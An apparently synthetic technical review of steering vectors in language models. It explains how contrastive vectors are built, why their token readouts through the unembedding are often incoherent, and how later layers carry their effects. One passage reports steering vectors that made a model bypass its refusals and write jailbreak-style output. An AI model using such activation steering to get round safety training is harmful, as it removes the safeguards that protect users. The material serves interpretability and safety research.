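# Behavioral steering vectors with no readable projection onto the vocabulary

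## How steering vectors are made and read through the vocabulary

A steering vector is a list of a few thousand numbers that a researcher adds to a language model's internal state while it runs, to change what it writes. The prompt and the model's weights stay the same. Researchers have used such vectors to make models refuse harmless questions, flatter their users, or drop one line of reasoning and start another. A vector is a behavioral direction if, like these, it produces a way of acting rather than a topic or a particular answer.

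In its last step for each word, a language model converts its internal state into a score for every word it could write next. Researchers can apply the same step to a steering vector alone, which produces a ranked list of words that they often treat as a description of the vector. Sometimes the words fit the vector's effect. Oddly, other vectors steer the model reliably even though their word lists are incoherent.

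### From text to scores

The model receives text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has about 256,000 of them. At each token position the model keeps a vector called the residual stream (2,304 numbers long in Gemma-2-2B) and passes it through a stack of layers. A layer does not replace this vector but adds something to it. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, writes the update as

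$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{block}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$. Each block has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feedforward network) works on each position separately. Both write their results into the residual stream by addition, and later layers have nothing else to read, so a vector that a researcher adds at layer 13 is part of the input to layer 14 and, through it, to everything after.

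At the bottom of the stack the residual stream holds little more than the identity of the current token. At the top it holds a prediction of the next one. The model extracts that prediction by normalizing the vector and multiplying it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row per vocabulary token:

$$\text{logits} = W_U \cdot \mathrm{norm}(h_L)$$

Each logit is the dot product of one token's row with the normalized vector, so a token gets a high logit when the vector has a large component in the direction of its row. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities.

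### Computing a sycophancy vector

The simplest method is *activation addition*, from *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023). It takes the activation for a prompt that represents a property, such as love, and subtracts the activation for a prompt that represents its opposite. The difference from a single pair also captures every other way the two prompts differ, so Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged the differences over hundreds of pairs. Most behavioral directions in the literature are some version of the resulting contrastive vector.

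Their data for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, shows how it goes. In one item a user named Harjit mentions being a Sikh, devoted to selfless service and equality, and asks which of two statements the assistant agrees with more. Statement (A) calls Sikh teachings essential to spiritual fulfillment. Statement (B) calls them a noble path, though not the only one. For this user (A) is the flattering choice. The researchers made two copies of the question, ended one with the letter A and the other with B, ran both through the model and recorded the residual stream at the letter. They did this for 1,000 questions and took the mean difference:

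$$v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,\,c^+,\,c^-)\in D} \big[a_L(p, c^+) - a_L(p, c^-)\big]$$

Here $p$ is the question, $c^+$ is the letter of the sycophantic answer, $c^-$ is the other letter, and $a_L$ is the activation at layer $L$. The two copies are identical up to the last letter, so Harjit's name and religion cancel. Subtracting leaves whatever the model computes from having just given one answer rather than the other.

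Panickssery and colleagues tested whether a single answer letter could represent a behavior by having Llama 2 7B Chat continue writing after each one. After (A) the model agreed with Harjit at length, and after (B) it brought up other spiritual paths. They also found that activations at the letter separate by A versus B in every layer, but separate by behavior only from about a third of the way through the model. A vector from an earlier layer would therefore mostly encode which letter was chosen.

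To steer, one adds the vector back at the chosen layer:

$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha v$$

The multiplier $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering, and a negative value reverses the direction. Panickssery and colleagues added the sycophancy vector at layer 13, at every position after the user's prompt. With $\alpha = 2$, the model told a user who proposed living on dessert that this was a great idea and would save on cooking. With $\alpha = -2$, it declined to recommend the diet and mentioned sugar and fat.

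The dessert answers make the method look slightly more effective than it is. GPT-4 graded answers to 50 open-ended questions for sycophancy on a ten-point scale, and the mean score was 0.58 without steering, 1.26 with a multiplier of 1 and 0.26 with a multiplier of −1. Both changes were in the intended direction, but they were small. On multiple-choice questions, the larger 13B model became slightly less sycophantic with either a positive or a negative multiplier. Whether a vector works therefore also has to be measured, and the result can differ between tests.

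Recent papers still use this method, with variations. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) builds its sycophancy vector from 100 questions, each with two written-out answers, one endorsing the user's false belief and one correcting it, and averages over all the answer tokens. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) ends both texts in a pair on the same token so that the difference between them isn't one of surface tokens. If the two texts have different tokens at the position where a vector is taken, the vector can contain the difference between those tokens, and its top words may then reflect the answer format more than the behavior.

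### The logit lens

The logit lens was introduced in 2020 as a way to see how a prediction develops across layers. It applies the final normalization and $W_U$ directly to the residual stream at an earlier layer, skipping the remaining layers. Since each layer only adds to a running sum, there is some reason to expect the middle layers to use roughly the same coordinates as the last.

Roughly is the word, though. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* points out that the method assumes the same coordinates in all layers, and that in early layers its output is uninterpretable. Billa put numbers on this for Gemma-2-2B, with five kinds of task such as sums and capital cities. In layers 0 to 15 the logit lens never once ranked the right answer first; right answers appeared abruptly between layers 18 and 24. (Two refinements, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens,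 try to correct for the change of coordinates.)

A steering vector is not an activation. It is a difference between averages, and no text need ever have produced it. But it has the same length as the residual stream, so the arithmetic goes through:

1. Apply the model's final normalization to $v$.
2. Multiply by $W_U$, which gives one score per vocabulary token.
3. Sort the scores.
4. Read the top of the list, usually somewhere between five and fifty tokens.

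The resulting list is a token readout. The bottom of the list is also informative because it approximates the readout of $-v$. *SV-Detect* (2026), which uses steering vectors to detect machine-written text, examines both ends. The top tokens of its vectors correspond to machine-written text, and they included "endeavors" and "utilizing" in all four language models tested.

Step 1 is easy to skip and should not be. Most current open models use a normalization called RMSNorm,

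$$\mathrm{norm}(x) = g \odot \frac{x}{\mathrm{rms}(x)}$$

which divides the vector by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain $g_i$. The division scales all token scores by the same positive number, so it cannot alter their order. The gains can. Gemma 2 stores each gain as its difference from one, a convention that Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, takes into account explicitly when reading emotion vectors out of the 27B model. Where the gains differ, some coordinates count for more than others when the model itself computes its scores, and a readout that treats them all alike ranks the tokens by a rule that the model does not use. Some software libraries fold the gains into $W_U$ beforehand, in which case multiplying by $W_U$ alone is enough. A paper that reports only "$W_U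 v$" may or may not have done this.

### Words as labels

A readout takes one matrix multiplication and no training, and it has become a routine check on a new direction. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for 171 emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 from stories about characters who feel them. Among their first results are the tokens these vectors raise most, which include "grief", "tears" and "lonely" for "sad", and "urgent" and "bankrupt" for "desperate".

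In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe the logit lens as a way to study what a direction means. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B to pick the safer of two options, found that the fine-tuning amounted to adding a nearly constant vector, and applied the lens to that vector. Its ten top tokens include "cautious", "cautions", "lowering" and "clarinet", along with words for reduction in Chinese, Kannada and Russian.

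*Label-free steering* (2026) uses readouts to compare two vectors for mathematical reasoning, one trained with labeled answers and one without. The vectors share no top tokens at any of the depths the paper lists. The paper treats this as evidence of different lexical tendencies and draws no conclusion about what either vector computes.

That caution is not universal. Behind the practice lies an assumption, which one can call words-as-concepts: the meaning of a direction is the set of words it promotes. There is a real argument for it. Suppose the added vector reached the top of the stack unaltered and the later layers did nothing in response. The final logits would then be

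$$W_U\,\frac{g \odot h_L + \alpha\,(g \odot v)}{\mathrm{rms}(h_L + \alpha v)}$$

and the second term ranks the tokens exactly as the readout of $v$ does. Under that condition the readout is a forecast of what steering will do.

Billa defends a strong version of the assumption, in which the projection of the steering direction through the unembedding governs the effect, and a direction that projects onto unrelated tokens has unpredictable results. The evidence for this is good. Across three models, the score that a vector's readout gives to a target token correlates at 0.73 to 0.84 with how much steering raises that token's probability. But all of Billa's main tests use prompts with a one-token right answer, such as "France" after a sentence about Paris. These tests are about as favorable to the assumption as a test can be, because the effect of steering is a change in the probability of one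 word, whereas flattering a user doesn't correspond to any single token.

The readout of a vector is different from the output of a steered model, although both consist of logits. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures steering by the gap between the logits of the wanted and the unwanted answer, with and without the vector added. Those logits depend on how the later layers process the added vector, while a readout of $v$ does not.

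### A vector that causes "Wait" without promoting it

Reasoning models often abandon a line of thought and try another, typically with a "Wait" or a "Hmm". Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for a vector that causes this backtracking in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. GPT-4o marked where the model backtracked in 300 of its reasoning traces. The researchers took activations at layer 10 of 32, from a window about 8 to 13 tokens before those points, and subtracted the average over the full traces. They also ran the same traces through Llama-3.1-8B, the base model that the reasoning model was built from, and computed a vector from its activations.

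Adding the base model's vector to the reasoning model made it backtrack far more. Vectors for other reasoning steps, such as deduction, had much less effect. Random noise had some effect, but also much less. Ward and colleagues tested whether the vector simply raises the score of "wait" by averaging its projection over every vocabulary token that contains "wait" or "but". They found no significant positive score. Vectors from later layers did project onto those words, but they were worse at causing backtracking.

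This is the clearest example of the puzzle, but it shows only that the expected words are missing, not that the readout is incoherent. Ward and colleagues scored a few chosen words and did not publish the top of the list, which might have been full of words about doubt or error.

Wang and colleagues give a clearer example of a list with no relevant tokens. They trained Gemma on distances and bearings from an unnamed city until it could identify the city as Tokyo, and also extracted a vector from that fine-tuning. Its top tokens include "teger", "URI", "engender" and "arrer", with scraps of Bengali and Cyrillic. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) found function vectors (steering vectors extracted from worked examples) that steer well but read out as "deo", "aber" and "oman", for tasks that include forming a plural. Neither the identity of a city nor forming a plural is a behavior,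 though.

A readout is incoherent when its top words share no meaning relevant to what the vector does. Every vector, even a random one, produces a score for every token, so there is always a top ten. The size of the scores doesn't show whether a readout is coherent. The highest logit is 0.08 in Wang and colleagues' list of caution words and 0.072 in the Tokyo list.

Some token lists look incoherent but aren't. A reader who doesn't know Kannada would mistake one of the caution words for noise, and "desper", "trem" and "paran" in the emotion readouts are the beginnings of words. A list can also be coherent despite an unrelated token such as "clarinet". How many such tokens make a list incoherent is a matter of judgment, and Wang and colleagues judged by hand, token by token, for vectors from ten layers. Readability also depends on the layer. Hollowell's emotion vectors in Gemma 2 27B became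 legible only around layers 22 to 26 of 46. A vector with a senseless readout at layer 15 may belong to a family that reads quite well at layer 30, so anyone who claims a readout is incoherent needs to state the layer, the lens and the length of the list.

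## Why a direction can change behavior without matching any word

A token readout predicts the effect of steering only if the later layers don't change their output in response to the added vector. In most experiments, many layers come after the vector and could respond to it. Panickssery and colleagues, for example, added their sycophancy vector at layer 13 of 32, with more than half of the network still to come.

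### Direct and indirect paths

If a researcher adds $\alpha v$ to the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the final state changes by

$$h'_L - h_L = \alpha v + \Delta(x,\alpha), \qquad \Delta(x,\alpha) = \sum_{k>\ell}\big[\mathrm{block}_k(h'_{k-1}) - \mathrm{block}_k(h_{k-1})\big]$$

where primes mark the steered run. The term $\alpha v$ is the direct path. It travels up the sum unchanged, and $W_U$ turns it into scores. The term $\Delta$ is the indirect path: everything that later attention and MLP layers write differently because $v$ was in their input. A readout of $v$ contains the direct path, up to normalization, and nothing of $\Delta$.

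The two terms also behave differently across a text. Apart from the rescaling in the final normalization, the direct path changes each token's logit by the same amount at every position of every answer. This is poorly suited to producing refusal, which needs "Sorry" at the start of a reply to a request but not in the middle of a recipe. $\Delta$ depends on the prompt $x$, so its effect can vary with the context.

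To first order, and leaving aside traffic between positions, the indirect path is

$$\Delta \approx \alpha\Big[\prod_k (I + B_k) - I\Big]v$$

with one matrix of derivatives $B_k$ for each remaining attention or MLP sublayer. With 16 layers left there are 32 factors. Multiplying them out gives $2^{32}$ terms, about 4.3 billion, and just one of them is the direct path. The count says nothing about size, though, and the direct term may still be the largest.

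Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, separated the two paths in a real model. They froze Qwen2.5-Math-7B and used reinforcement learning to train a single added vector, at one layer at a time, to improve its answers to math problems. Only the unembedding follows the last layer, so a vector added there can act only through the direct path. That vector's top token is "To". Appending "To" to each prompt raised the unsteered model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain.

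The vector trained one layer earlier passes through a single block, and it improved accuracy more than the last-layer vector did. When Sinii and colleagues added it after the block instead of before, which cuts off the indirect path, its effect shrank to roughly that of the last-layer vector. When they added it between the block's attention and its MLP, more than half of the gain remained, so the MLP evidently accounted for much of the effect. With both paths intact, the vector promoted "To" in the output as well, but it also favored "calculations" over "solution", and newlines and Python comment markers over continuing a sentence. If one block can change a vector's effect this much, a readout taken in the middle of a network is a poor predictor of the vector's effect on the output unless there is some reason to think $\Delta$ is small.

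For one-word answers there is such a reason. Billa approximates the steered output as the original output plus the projection of the vector, which amounts to dropping $\Delta$, and in late layers the approximation works. Concepts that the logit lens recovers well, such as the continent a country belongs to, steer well (a gain of 0.77 in the target's probability in Llama 8B). Parity, which the lens hardly recovers at all, typically gains less than 0.01. Billa also measured how strongly the later layers amplify a small random nudge at each layer. Across five kinds of task the success of steering correlates at −0.71 with that amplification. Someone who wants to promote one particular word would rather have the remaining layers do nothing. (Both quantities change with depth, which may account for some of the correlation.)

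Billa's refusal demonstration doesn't test the principle that projection governs the effect. Steering refusal works at the middle layer of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, while steering facts at the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B has no effect. Billa attributes the success to how well the direction separates the two sets of examples, with a separability of 0.988, and not to what the direction projects onto.

### A model with four coordinates

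A very small model shows how the indirect path can carry the whole effect. Its residual stream has four coordinates. The first two are the scores of the words "sorry" and "sure", and $W_U$ has nonzero weights on these two only. The third is a mode, normally 0. The fourth is 1 if the prompt contains a request and 0 if it doesn't. A later neuron computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{mode} + \text{request} - 1.5)$$

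where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the model adds 4 times the result to "sorry". There is no final normalization.

The steering vector is $v = (0,0,1,0)$, which switches the mode on. Its readout is zero for both words. Without steering, the neuron's input is −0.5 on a request and −1.5 otherwise, so the neuron is off. With $v$ added, the input on a request becomes 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the neuron turns on and "sorry" gains 2. Without a request, the input is −0.5 and the neuron stays off. The vector therefore makes the model refuse requests but doesn't change its output on other text.

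The effect depends on the multiplier:

| Multiplier $\alpha$ | Gain of "sorry" on a request | Gain of "sorry" elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 |

Below 0.5, the vector has no effect. Above 1.5, it raises the score for "sorry" everywhere and so starts to lose its selectivity. The neuron is off in every unsteered prompt, so the local derivative of that score with respect to the mode is also zero. A lens that corrects the readout with derivatives averaged over prompts, such as the Jacobian lens, would therefore return zero.

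In a real network, the derivative is unlikely to be exactly zero. A model has many thousands of neurons, some of which are already active on any given prompt, and most current models use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU.

The toy $W_U$ is also unrealistic in its shape. It has two rows and four columns, so many nonzero vectors are perpendicular to both rows and have a readout of zero. In Gemma-2-2B, $W_U$ has over a hundred times as many rows as columns. Unless those rows fail to span the space, only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them, so a mode in a real model has to overlap with some tokens.

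So the expected result is a scattered list. Suppose a vector were unrelated to every token and the rows pointed in independent random directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, with 4,096 coordinates, the cosine similarity between the vector and a given row would typically be about 1/64, or 0.016. But the vocabulary has around 128,000 tokens, and the largest of that many random values lies about 4.5 standard deviations out, at a cosine of roughly 0.07. The top token would be arbitrary, and could be "aber". The 0.07 figure is only a rough guide, because variants of a word lie close together and real rows are therefore not independent. For comparison, the last-layer vector that Sinii and colleagues trained for Llama, which acts on the output directly, reaches 0.12 with its best token.

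### Directions for reading and directions for steering

Reading a concept and steering it generally take different vectors, even with no layers between the vector and the output. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) derived this for the last layer in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. At that layer, a context $x$ has a vector $\lambda(x)$, a word $y$ has a vector $\gamma(y)$ (its row of $W_U$), and the probability of the word is proportional to $\exp(\lambda(x)^\top\gamma(y))$. They define a concept as something that can vary while everything else stays fixed, such as male⇒female, and they assume that its value can be determined from the output word. For example, "king" is male and "queen" is female.

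Such a concept can have a direction in each of the two spaces.

- The *unembedding representation* $\bar\gamma_W$ is the shared direction of word differences such as $\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})$ and $\gamma(\text{woman}) - \gamma(\text{man})$. The dot product of a context with $\bar\gamma_W$ gives the log-odds of "queen" over "king", up to a positive factor. This direction serves for reading.
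- The *embedding representation* $\bar\lambda_W$ is the shared direction of differences between contexts, such as one that begins "She is the monarch of England" minus one that begins "He is the monarch of England". Adding $\bar\lambda_W$ raises the odds of "queen" over "king" and leaves the odds of "King" over "king" alone. This direction serves for steering.

Park and colleagues proved that the two are linked by

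$$\bar\lambda_W^\top \bar\gamma_W > 0, \qquad \bar\lambda_W^\top \bar\gamma_Z = 0$$

for every concept $Z$ that can vary independently of $W$. A steering direction therefore depends on all the other concepts it has to leave alone, and it can point almost anywhere relative to the reading direction. Take two dimensions, with $\bar\gamma_W = (1,0)$ and $\bar\gamma_Z = (10,1)$. The steering direction for $W$ must be perpendicular to $\bar\gamma_Z$, which gives $(1,-10)$, and its cosine with $\bar\gamma_W$ is only 0.1.

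To convert one kind of direction into the other, Park and colleagues introduced the *causal inner product*, under which independent concepts are perpendicular. Their estimate of it is

$$\langle \bar\gamma, \bar\gamma' \rangle_C = \bar\gamma^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,\bar\gamma'$$

with the covariance taken over the vocabulary. The idea behind it is that learning that a randomly drawn word is French tells one very little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The conversion is then $\bar\lambda_W = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\bar\gamma_W$. The ordinary dot product between two word vectors has no special standing here. One can replace every $\gamma$ by $A\gamma$ and every $\lambda$ by $A^{-\top}\lambda$, for any invertible matrix $A$, and all the probabilities stay the same while the angles between words change.

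In tests of 27 concepts on LLaMA-2 7B, the word pairs for every concept except thing⇒part lined up with a common direction. After "Long live the", the model's most likely next word is "king". Adding a small multiple of the converted male⇒female direction changed it to "queen", and larger multiples brought in "lady" and "woman".

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) object that the perpendicularity Park and colleagues observed appears almost everywhere, even where it shouldn't. This is a strong objection, because the inverse covariance evens out the spread of the word vectors in all directions, and in thousands of dimensions almost any two unrelated vectors are then close to perpendicular. It weakens the geometric evidence much more than the steering results, because steering in a wrong direction would not have produced "queen".

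At the last layer, the logit lens multiplies a steering direction by the $\gamma(y)$, just as the model itself does. The score it gives to $y$ is $\gamma(y)^\top\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\bar\gamma_W$, the causal inner product of the word with the concept, so "queen" outranks "king" and "woman" outranks "man". If every behavior were a concept of this kind and every steering vector were a last-layer vector, the resulting word lists should be coherent.

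Behavioral directions fall outside the theory for two reasons. A behavior like flattery can't be defined by pairs of words, because neutral words don't each have a flattering counterpart. Researchers also usually add these vectors in middle layers, which Park and colleagues leave to future work.

The distinction does undermine a readout when the direction comes from a linear probe. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies an activation by a list of weights, so its weights are a reading direction. Projecting them through $W_U$ multiplies reading directions by other reading directions, and the result depends on the arbitrary choice of $A$. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, extend the point to any layer. Doubling the scale of a coordinate doubles the corresponding entry of a steering vector, but a probe's weight must halve to give the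 same reading. They prove that no rule can convert one into the other under all such changes unless someone first chooses an inner product. Contrastive vectors are differences of activations, so they are already the right kind of vector for steering.

The mismatch causes problems in practice. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma-3-4B from base verbs to third-person forms on a sentence ending in "to build and". Adding the probe's weights to the final representation also raised the probability of unrelated tokens such as "to". Their alternative takes small steps, correcting each with the covariance of the word vectors under the current prediction, and moves probability directly from "maintain" to "maintains". They also criticize the 2023 account for relying on logit differences, because the odds between two words can stay the same while both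 probabilities collapse. This work also concerns only the final layer.

### Many vectors with the same effect

A readout describes a vector. Whether it can also describe a behavior depends on whether the behavior determines the vector, and Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that it does not. Let $J_\ell(x)$ be the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of all logits with respect to the activation at layer $\ell$. For small steps,

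$$\text{logits}(x, \alpha v) \approx \text{logits}(x, 0) + \alpha J_\ell(x)v$$

If a vector $v_0$ is in the null space of the Jacobian, so that $J_\ell(x)v_0 = 0$, then $v + \beta v_0$ has the same first-order effect as $v$ for every number $\beta$. Their readouts, however, differ by $\beta\,W_U(g \odot v_0)$, which grows without bound as $\beta$ increases. Two vectors could therefore steer identically to first order and still have completely different word lists.

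The argument works only if the Jacobian has a null space, which it does not obviously have. The Jacobian has a row for every token and only $d$ columns, so its shape does not guarantee one. It factors into three parts: the later layers, the final normalization and $W_U$. $W_U$ loses nothing as long as its rows span the space. The normalization discards the length of the final state, so it loses only the direction that changes that length. The later layers lose a direction only if the change in what they add cancels it exactly. An exact null direction must therefore be one that the later layers cancel or turn into a pure change of length.

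More prompts shrink the null space further. A $v_0$ that is harmless in general must lie in the null space for every prompt. The direction that only lengthens the final state usually differs between prompts, so two prompts can be enough to rule it out. Each new token in a long answer adds more conditions. The argument is also weaker for large steps, because the approximation's error grows with $\alpha^2$. In the four-coordinate model, $v$ itself is in the null space for every prompt, but at $\alpha = 1$ it still adds 2 to "sorry".

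An approximate null space, meaning directions that the later layers mostly dampen, remains plausible. Venkatesh and Kurapath appeal to effective rank, a count of the directions that matter appreciably, but they estimated it from the covariance of activations over 200 prompts, not from the Jacobian. They found effective ranks of 57 to 63 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 116 to 139 in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. These ranks measure how activations vary, not what later layers respond to, and they concede that they have not verified the link between the two. If each prompt supplied one activation, the estimated rank could not have exceeded 199 in any model. The paper also reports null-space fractions of 86 to 94%, but its own formula gives 93 to 99% for these ranks.

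In their main experiment, they computed contrastive vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness, added a random perpendicular vector to each, and had classifiers score the steered texts. The difference between steering with and without the random vector averaged 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below 0.2, their threshold for a negligible effect. But the random vector had length one while the steering vector kept its natural length, so the change may have been tiny relative to the steering vector. In a separate test across types of prompt, the difference reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, which they attribute to noisy classifiers.

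They also compared contrastive vectors with vectors from principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variance. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the scores differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. But this compares two steered texts, so a small difference can also mean that neither vector changed the trait much.

Their logit test is more informative because the perpendicular vector in it was as long as the steering vector. If the perpendicular vector lay in the null space, adding it would have barely moved the logits, but it moved them 54 to 105% as far as the steering vector did. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasize instead that adding the perpendicular vector changed the logits only 0.47 to 0.73 times as much as replacing the steering vector with a random one. But replacing a vector removes one effect and adds another. If the two effects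 are equally large and unrelated, the total change is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large as either, and the ratio comes to 0.71 even with no null space. The ratios for Qwen are between 0.67 and 0.73.

The experiments therefore suggest only that a vector can change the logits a good deal without changing how polite the text is. They don't show that perpendicular directions are inert, but the weaker claim matters more for behavioral directions. If one scores a behavior with a single number, that number has one gradient, and to first order all $d-1$ directions perpendicular to the gradient leave the score unchanged. Matching a politeness score is thus a much looser requirement than matching every logit.

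### Perpendicular vectors that converge

The four-coordinate model contains two perpendicular vectors with the same effect. The neuron depends only on the sum of mode and request, so $(0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,0,1)$ raise "sorry" on the same prompts and by the same amount. One means that the model is in refusal mode and the other that a request is present, but no one could distinguish them by observing the output.

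A 2024 experiment, which Sinii and colleagues cite, found this on a much larger scale in Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat. It started from a vector at layer 8 that made the model respond with a Python class named Bomb when asked about building a bomb. Gradient descent then produced more vectors, each perpendicular to all the earlier ones, that led to nearly the same activations at layer 16. The residual stream has 2,048 dimensions, and more than 800 of these vectors still made the model write code, a few in languages other than Python. The later vectors began to produce refusals and jailbreaks.

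The original vector had length 7 and the new ones about 20, and the new ones that were tested stopped working when shortened to 7. If the layers in between acted linearly, the mean of 20 equally effective vectors would be as effective as each of them, but the mean produced a plain refusal. A mean of $n$ vectors did produce code again when multiplied by $\sqrt{n}$, which restores the usual length. The plain mean should have worked if all 800 vectors shared a single effective direction, and the rescaled mean's success is hard to explain if each vector has its own threshold. One conjecture that would fit both results is that the effect depends on a vector's total length within some large subspace.

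The search required the vectors to agree at layer 16, so their agreement there is expected. An unsupervised search provides more useful evidence because it did not train vectors to agree. It looked only for perpendicular vectors with large downstream effects, and it found two that both bypassed the model's refusals. The changes they caused in later layers had a cosine similarity of 0.52 over all tokens and 0.87 at the marker just before the model's answer. The average over all pairs of vectors from that search was 0.25, so some convergence occurs even between vectors with different effects.

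Sinii and colleagues followed their trained vectors through Qwen2.5-Math-7B in the same way. When the change from an early vector reached a later layer, it was nearly perpendicular to the vector they had trained for that layer. At the top of the network, though, the average changes from all steering layers except the last had pairwise cosines of at least 0.75, compared with about 0.21 for the last-layer vector. Vectors from different depths thus start in unrelated directions but push the final state in much the same way. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) reports that refusal vectors from different steering methods also work through a shared circuit.

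This convergence helps explain why the readouts are incoherent. When the model runs, $W_U$ multiplies the final-layer change that the early vector causes, not the vector itself. If many unrelated directions at layer 8 lead to the same final-layer change, most of them can't resemble it.

Directions are not always interchangeable. Sinii and colleagues also trained new vectors at layers 14 and 15, constrained to be perpendicular to the originals, and neither matched the original's accuracy. Improving a model's mathematical reasoning is more demanding than making it output code, which may be why substitutes were harder to find.

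### What predicts reliable steering

If a behavioral vector doesn't work by projecting onto words, something else should predict which vectors are reliable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* looks for a predictor in the activations at the steered layer. It uses contrastive vectors for 36 sets of questions about assistant behavior and personality in Llama 2 7B Chat.

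Two measures predict how reliably a vector steers. The first is agreement among the training examples. Each pair of answers gives its own activation difference, and steering is more reliable when these differences have high cosine similarity with one another, and hence with their mean $v$. The second is separability, which is how far apart the examples with and without the behavior lie, relative to their spread, when their activations are projected onto the line through the two class means. Neither measure involves $W_U$, so a mode like the one in the four-coordinate model could score perfectly on both.

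The thesis also reports that vectors built for the same behaviors from seven types of prompt pointed in distinct directions but performed about equally well. Question sets that were hard to steer with one type of prompt tended to be hard to steer with the others. Reliability seems to depend more on the behavior and how the model represents it at that layer than on which of several workable directions is extracted. The thesis attributes the failures to nonlinear representations, which adding a single fixed vector approximates too crudely.

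## What behavioral steering vectors show when projected onto tokens

Few papers that steer a behavior also print the vector's top tokens, and only some of the published lists are coherent. The top tokens of a vector for choosing safe options are words about caution and reduction, and those of most emotion vectors are emotion words. Two refusal vectors yield unrelated fragments, although both steer well. The sample is too small and uneven to estimate what percentage of behavioral vectors have incoherent top tokens.

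The table lists the main readouts. The last two rows come from *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* by Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), who trained *steering tokens*. The model receives these vectors as extra words after the prompt, not as additions to a middle layer.

| Behavior | Model and layer | Method | Top tokens | Verdict | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
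| Choosing safe options | Gemma 3 12B, 22 | Average change from fine-tuning | "lowering", "cautious", "reductions" | Coherent | Wang and colleagues |
| Backtracking | Llama-3.1-8B, 10 | Contrastive | No list; "wait" and "but" not raised | Undecided | Ward and colleagues |
| Refusal | Qwen 3 8B, 20 | Contrastive | "illegal", "unethical", "illegally" | Coherent | *What Drives Representation Steering?* |
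| Refusal | Llama 3.2 3B, 12 | Contrastive | "istan", "nowhere", "sympath" | Incoherent | *What Drives Representation Steering?* |
| Refusal | Gemma 2 2B, 15 | Trained on example responses | "disambiguazione", "httphttps", "Lähteet" | Incoherent | *What Drives Representation Steering?* |
| Nervousness | Gemma 2 27B, 31 | Contrastive | "Anxiety", "nervousness", "nervously" | Coherent | Hollowell |
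| Guilt | Gemma 2 27B, 31 | Contrastive | "guilt", "carteles", "irée", "etl" | Mostly incoherent | Hollowell |
| Guilt | Claude Sonnet 4.5, about two-thirds up | Contrastive | "guilt", "conscience", "guilty", "shame", "blamed" | Coherent | Sofroniew and colleagues, quoted by Hollowell |
| Sycophancy and honesty | Qwen2.5-7B, 25 | Principal components | "indeed", "truly", "sure"; at the other end "fact", "false" | Mixed | *PCA-guided Activation Scaling* |
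| Sycophancy and honesty | Gemma 2 9B, 20 | Principal components | "MockMvc", "Toxic"; at the other end "arguably", "sunny" | Mixed | *PCA-guided Activation Scaling* |
| Answering in French | Qwen3-8B and Llama 3 8B, input | Trained to imitate an instruction | "French" | Coherent | Radevski and colleagues |
| Combining instructions | Qwen3-8B and Llama 3 8B, input | Trained from zero | No related words | Incoherent | Radevski and colleagues |

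Contrastive vectors for sycophancy and personas are among the most widely used, but logit-lens token lists for them are hard to find and may not exist. Persona directions do have readouts under the Jacobian lens. The only honesty readout in the table is one end of the sycophancy components. Hollowell didn't test whether the Gemma emotion vectors steer, so the Gemma guilt vector can't be counted as an example of a vector that steers but has no readable projection.

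### Risky and safe choices

The most systematic count is by Wang and colleagues, who fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on scenarios with a risky and a safe option, without labeling them. One version of the model learned to always pick the safe option, and another learned to always pick the risky one. They then tested whether the model could identify its own attitude to risk, which the training data never stated.

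The fine-tuning changed only a small adapter on the MLP of a single layer. Single-layer adapters at layers 20 to 30 worked as well as adapters on every layer, and performance peaked around layer 22. To see what the adapter did, the researchers compared the MLP's output with and without it at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from a passage about Nelson chasing the French fleet. Almost all the differences lay along one line, whichever text the tokens came from. The researchers scaled the differences from one text to length one and averaged them to get a steering vector.

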